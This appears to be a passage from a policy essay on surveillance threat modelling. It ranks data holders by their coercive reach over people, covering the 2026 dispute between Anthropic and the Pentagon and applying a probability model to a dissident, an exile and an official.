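Thresholds make sense against espionage because a service looking for spies among an embassy's staff, for instance, needs files on nearly all the real diplomats. But they are a poor guide to the danger for exiles. A list of 900 phones belonging to Uyghurs in Virginia would fall below the limit for location data, although Chinese police could use it to decide whose parents to visit. A separate 2024 law bars data brokers from selling sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in any amount, but it doesn't cover companies that sell data they collected themselves. Neither measure stops sales to Saudi Arabia or to American police. A Texas sheriff, who can arrest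 people in Texas, can buy location records that a company in Shanghai can't.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or CCTV, and using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile of their personality. It also bans social scoring, using AI to infer people's emotions at work or school, and using biometric data to infer someone's religion or politics.

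One of the EU AI Act's bans depends on who holds the data. Police generally may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. The ban doesn't cover a shop with the same cameras, though privacy law may. The shop also has much less power over the people it recognises. But the Act exempts systems used only for defence or national security, so a domestic intelligence agency can avoid all the bans.

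The word "live" also leaves a gap. In 2025 Hungary banned Pride marches and allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Campaigners said this broke the Act, but whether it did depends partly on how soon after the march the police compare the pictures. A delay of a few hours makes little difference to someone who marched, because the police can fine her either way.

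AI companies have their own rules. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 follows the EU list quite closely and requires OpenAI's approval for national security work. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 bans tracking people's location or communications without their consent, though Anthropic can agree on different terms with government customers.

Surveillance is missing from some of the frameworks that companies use to decide whether a new model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version also covers manipulation, but not surveillance. Lermen and colleagues measured how often an AI system could find a known person's anonymous account, and companies could easily run the same test on each new model before release.

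In *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism* (Schneier on Security, September 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that ordinary Americans' threat model was changing. They used to worry mostly about companies that wanted to sell them things. Now many also fear the government, which holds tax returns, health records and other information that people had to disclose by law, and can add whatever data companies sell or hand over. Companies have been collecting this data for years, but in Schneier's account the main change is that the government no longer respects the old limits on sharing and combining data.

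Schneier thought that surveillance of people the government targets by name "doesn't scale", so most people had more to fear from mass searches that happened to flag them. That part of his essay quickly became outdated. He imagined an official assigned to each apartment building, with enough time to read every resident's messages. The Chinese office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month already came fairly close to this, with far fewer officials.

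### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic disagreed with the US Defense Department over who decides how the military may use AI. Anthropic's contract barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. In January the department asked for unrestricted use for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

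In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but refused to support its use for mass surveillance at home. He pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. The department's spokesman said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal. Both men could be right if the department doesn't count analyzing purchased data as surveillance.

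On February 27, the day after Amodei's statement, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Amodei says the government had never applied this label to an American company. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Defense Department.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main terms, which let the department use the models for all lawful purposes, but not for "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. On March 2 the two sides added a ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring US persons, including with purchased data. The NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use the models. The models run only in the cloud, behind OpenAI's safety filters, and the company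 says this will let it check that the department keeps to the limits.

The March wording is stricter than Amodei's in one respect, because it covers surveillance of a single journalist as well as mass surveillance. But it does not cover a foreign student in Chicago who isn't a permanent resident, even though American officers can arrest and deport her. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* objects that the government has long stretched the meaning of "legal" to cover sweeping surveillance. The Intercept (2026) complains that OpenAI has given the public no proof that its limits hold.

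In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, for "lawful operational use". Google's contract reportedly says its models shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* cites a source who said Google has no veto. In July Senator Warren's office (2026) wrote that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about safeguards in the contracts.

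Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) quotes her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail.

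In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it.

US law largely bars the armed forces from policing civilians, so the danger to Americans from Defense Department surveillance depends heavily on whether its analysts pass names to agencies that can make arrests, such as the FBI or ICE. OpenAI's contract with the department rules out domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by" the law. A clear limit on passing names to such agencies would address the danger more directly than a ban on "mass" surveillance.

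### A model built around the holder

A threat model could start from the holder and use the formula for expected harm in four steps:

1. List everyone who has the data or could get it through a legal order, purchase, theft or conquest. Treat agencies of the same government as separate holders, and include governments that might come to power later.
2. For each holder, estimate the chance that it gets the data (P), identifies the person (I), has a motive to act (M) and can reach them with force (R). Do the same for the person's relatives and contacts.
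3. Find the factor that is cheapest to lower.
4. Repeat the exercise when a government changes, the person crosses a border, a company changes hands or a much better AI tool appears.

Halving any factor halves the danger of force, so it makes sense to start with the one that is easiest to halve, even if another looks more alarming. A dissident who can't shrink the police force may still be able to halve the chance that it identifies her.

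The estimates will be rough. Suppose each of the four factors is typically off threefold and the errors are independent. The ratio between two holders will then typically be off by a factor of about 20. If one holder comes out 1,000 times as dangerous as another, it very probably is more dangerous, but a fivefold difference is within the typical error.

The table applies the model to a dissident, an exile and an official, with invented odds for a single year.

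| Who might suffer force | Holder | P | I | M | R | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissident at home | Local police | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 in 22 |
| Dissident at home | Foreign spy service | 1 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 in 330,000 |
| Exile | Home government | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Exile's brother | Home government | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 in 11 |
| Official | Foreign spy service | 0.9 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 1 in 56,000 |
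| Official | Own government | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 1 in 1,100 |

#### The dissident

The dissident lives in the capital of a repressive state and criticises its government from an anonymous account. Anyone can read her posts, so P is 1 for every holder. The foreign spies are better than the police at identifying her, but they pose very little threat to her unless they tell the police.

Leaving the country would reduce her risk the most, but she could lose her job and her home. Staying anonymous would disrupt her life less. She could use a provider with no staff in her country, register without a phone number and stop mentioning her work or neighbourhood. If these steps lowered I from 0.1 to 0.02, her risk would fall to about 1 in 110. She could also start a new account every few months, since AI is much better at matching accounts that contain many remarks. But she would lose readers each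 time, and the police might still connect the accounts by her writing style.

#### The exile

The exile lives in Toronto and publishes under her own name, so deleting old posts won't make her harder to identify. She can keep R low by staying away from her government's consulates and from countries that cooperate with its police.

The government is 90 times as likely to use force against her brother at home as against her, even though it has much less interest in him. Getting him out of the country would help the most, but the government may have taken his passport. Publicity might make his arrest more embarrassing for the government, or it might persuade officials that he is useful as a hostage.

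She can do more for people at home who write to her in secret. The police don't yet know who they are, so encrypted messages that delete themselves may protect them with almost no drawbacks. Her private messages therefore need more protection than anything she has published.

#### The official

The official lives in Virginia and has a security clearance. A foreign intelligence service has probably stolen her background file, and nobody can make it return the file. Its reach over her, R, is small at home but might rise from 0.001 to 0.5 on a private trip to its country. She would then be 500 times as exposed, so the easiest protection is to holiday somewhere else. US rules already require people with clearances to report most private trips abroad in advance.

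Much of what the foreign service could do to her, such as having a fake recruiter approach her in a friendly way, needs no force. This belongs under N, and training can lower it. She could also put a contact in that country in far more danger than herself, so the contact needs a separate row.

By this estimate, her own government is 50 times as dangerous to her as the foreign service. The numbers are so rough that they barely support ranking the two, and the ranking depends on M. To get her clearance, she had to disclose her debts, foreign contacts and any recent drug use. Schneier cites the Trump administration's pursuit of perceived enemies for alleged mortgage fraud as an example of using such data as a weapon. If a new appointee made officials like her 20 times as likely to become targets, her risk would rise to about 1 in 56 with no change to her file.

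### Remedies and the factors they lower

Deletion lowers P, mainly for holders who don't have the data yet. A company can't hand over messages it no longer has, though Schneier warns that backups may survive. Encryption also lowers P for anyone without the key. Schneier recommends it against mass surveillance, but it won't keep the NSA out of a phone the agency badly wants to read, or stop a border officer from making the owner unlock the phone. Encryption often doesn't hide who wrote to whom, which may be all the police need to find an exile's contacts.

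Storing data abroad lowers P if the local police have no power over the company, but not if they can threaten its staff. It may also do little against an invader. A week before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's parliament changed the law so that government agencies could move data to cloud servers abroad. This protected the records from Russian missiles, but a copy abroad doesn't protect residents if Russian troops capture a town hall that still holds the original.

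Separating agencies lowers P for the officials who have a motive to misuse the data, but agencies that share records can catch more fraud. The separation can also end suddenly, as it did when the IRS gave immigrants' addresses to ICE. An agency that deletes old addresses has fewer to hand over if its leaders later decide to cooperate.

Warrants act mainly on M. Officers who must show a judge their reason for suspecting someone can't search everyone's records to find one, as Israeli officers reportedly did with stored calls. But a warrant rule does little if the police can buy the same records. The US House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap in April 2024, but the Senate didn't take it up before that Congress ended. AI makes the gap more serious because it lets agencies read everything they buy. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, raised the danger of applying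 AI to the government's data in the Anthropic case.

AI companies can also restrict customers that have police powers. Without a good model, a police force identifies fewer people and reads fewer conversations that might give it a motive, so both I and M fall. In September 2025 Semafor reported that Anthropic had turned down contractors who wanted to use Claude for surveillance on behalf of federal law enforcement agencies.

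An AI company's refusal to let the police use its model for surveillance takes effect immediately and needs no new law, but it achieves little if the police can easily switch to another model. Suppose the best model would find 45 percent of the accounts the police are looking for, and the next best would find 40 percent. Refusing them the best model would then protect only about one in nine of the people it would have exposed. The authorities in Mali and China already run models on their own computers, where no company can refuse their requests.

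An AI company could match its checks to each customer's coercive reach. A marketing firm that sorts complaints needs little supervision, but the company could require a police force that searches the messages of its own city's residents to show a court order and keep a log for outside inspectors. This is easier than judging motives, because the company usually knows who its customer is and whom that customer can arrest.

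Oversight of enforcement lowers R and S, the severity of the force, and can still help after the data have leaked. In the earlier example of a city of a million people, an accurate AI system led the police to detain about 6,700 innocent residents. If each spends a month in jail, together they lose 201,000 days of freedom. If a judge hears every case after two days and frees nine in ten of the innocent, they lose about 32,000 days, or 84 percent less. Judges could identify the innocent much better if the police had to disclose how they found each suspect. In Texas, defence lawyers could not name a case in which court records mentioned the Tangles platform.

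Independent judges are rarest in the countries with the most dangerous police, so a dissident in a repressive state has to rely mostly on lowering P and I, which she and foreign companies can do without the government's consent. Warrants and court hearings can do much more in a democracy, as long as officials obey the courts.

### Objections

Ranking data holders by how dangerous they are requires judging governments, which is a political act. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company embedded in military systems can't expect "a private veto over lawful operations". Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, took Anthropic's side in the lawsuit but wants surveillance limited by Congress rather than by contracts between companies and the military. Both are right that an executive's opinion of the current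 administration is a weak basis for protecting anyone's privacy.

A law could reduce the problem by setting stricter limits on any data holder with the legal power to detain the people in its data, and relaxing them if those people can challenge their detention in an independent court. The same test would apply to the police in Chicago and in Shanghai. Someone would still have to decide which courts are independent, and governments that failed the test would complain. But the Justice Department's rule, which counts records, also involves political judgement, since it names six countries.

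The coercive reach of whoever holds the data can change faster than anyone can delete it. In August 2021 the Taliban took Kabul nine days after capturing their first provincial capital. European law gives an organisation a month to respond to one person's erasure request. An agency that starts deleting when a hostile army approaches will often be too late, especially if contractors and allies hold copies. A threat model built around the holder therefore also needs limits on how much data is held. Collecting less and deleting on a schedule have to start while the holder is still trustworthy.

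The objection about foreigners is harder to answer, because a government that may watch people more freely when it can't arrest them has an excuse to spy on everyone abroad. Amodei's terms and OpenAI's both restrict only domestic surveillance, much as Section 702 let the NSA target foreigners abroad without individual court orders.

Threat models should also account for the people with whom an agency might share data. Suppose an American agency holds the emails of a government critic in Cairo and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching her itself. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance that it passes her name to the Egyptian police, who would then have a 9 in 10 chance of reaching her. The second route is nine times as dangerous as the first, assuming both would want to act. A rule based on reach should therefore limit what agencies tell foreign police. Neither Amodei's statement nor OpenAI's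 published terms mentions such a limit.

The problem would grow if every government adopted the same rule. German agencies could watch Americans, American agencies could watch Germans, and each could give the results to the other country's police. Laws could bar police from accepting an ally's information if they couldn't lawfully have collected it themselves. But even under a perfect ban on sharing, the American agency could keep reading the Cairo woman's email as long as it told nobody. Under the model, this would be almost harmless, so anyone who thinks secretly reading her email wrongs her needs another reason to forbid it.
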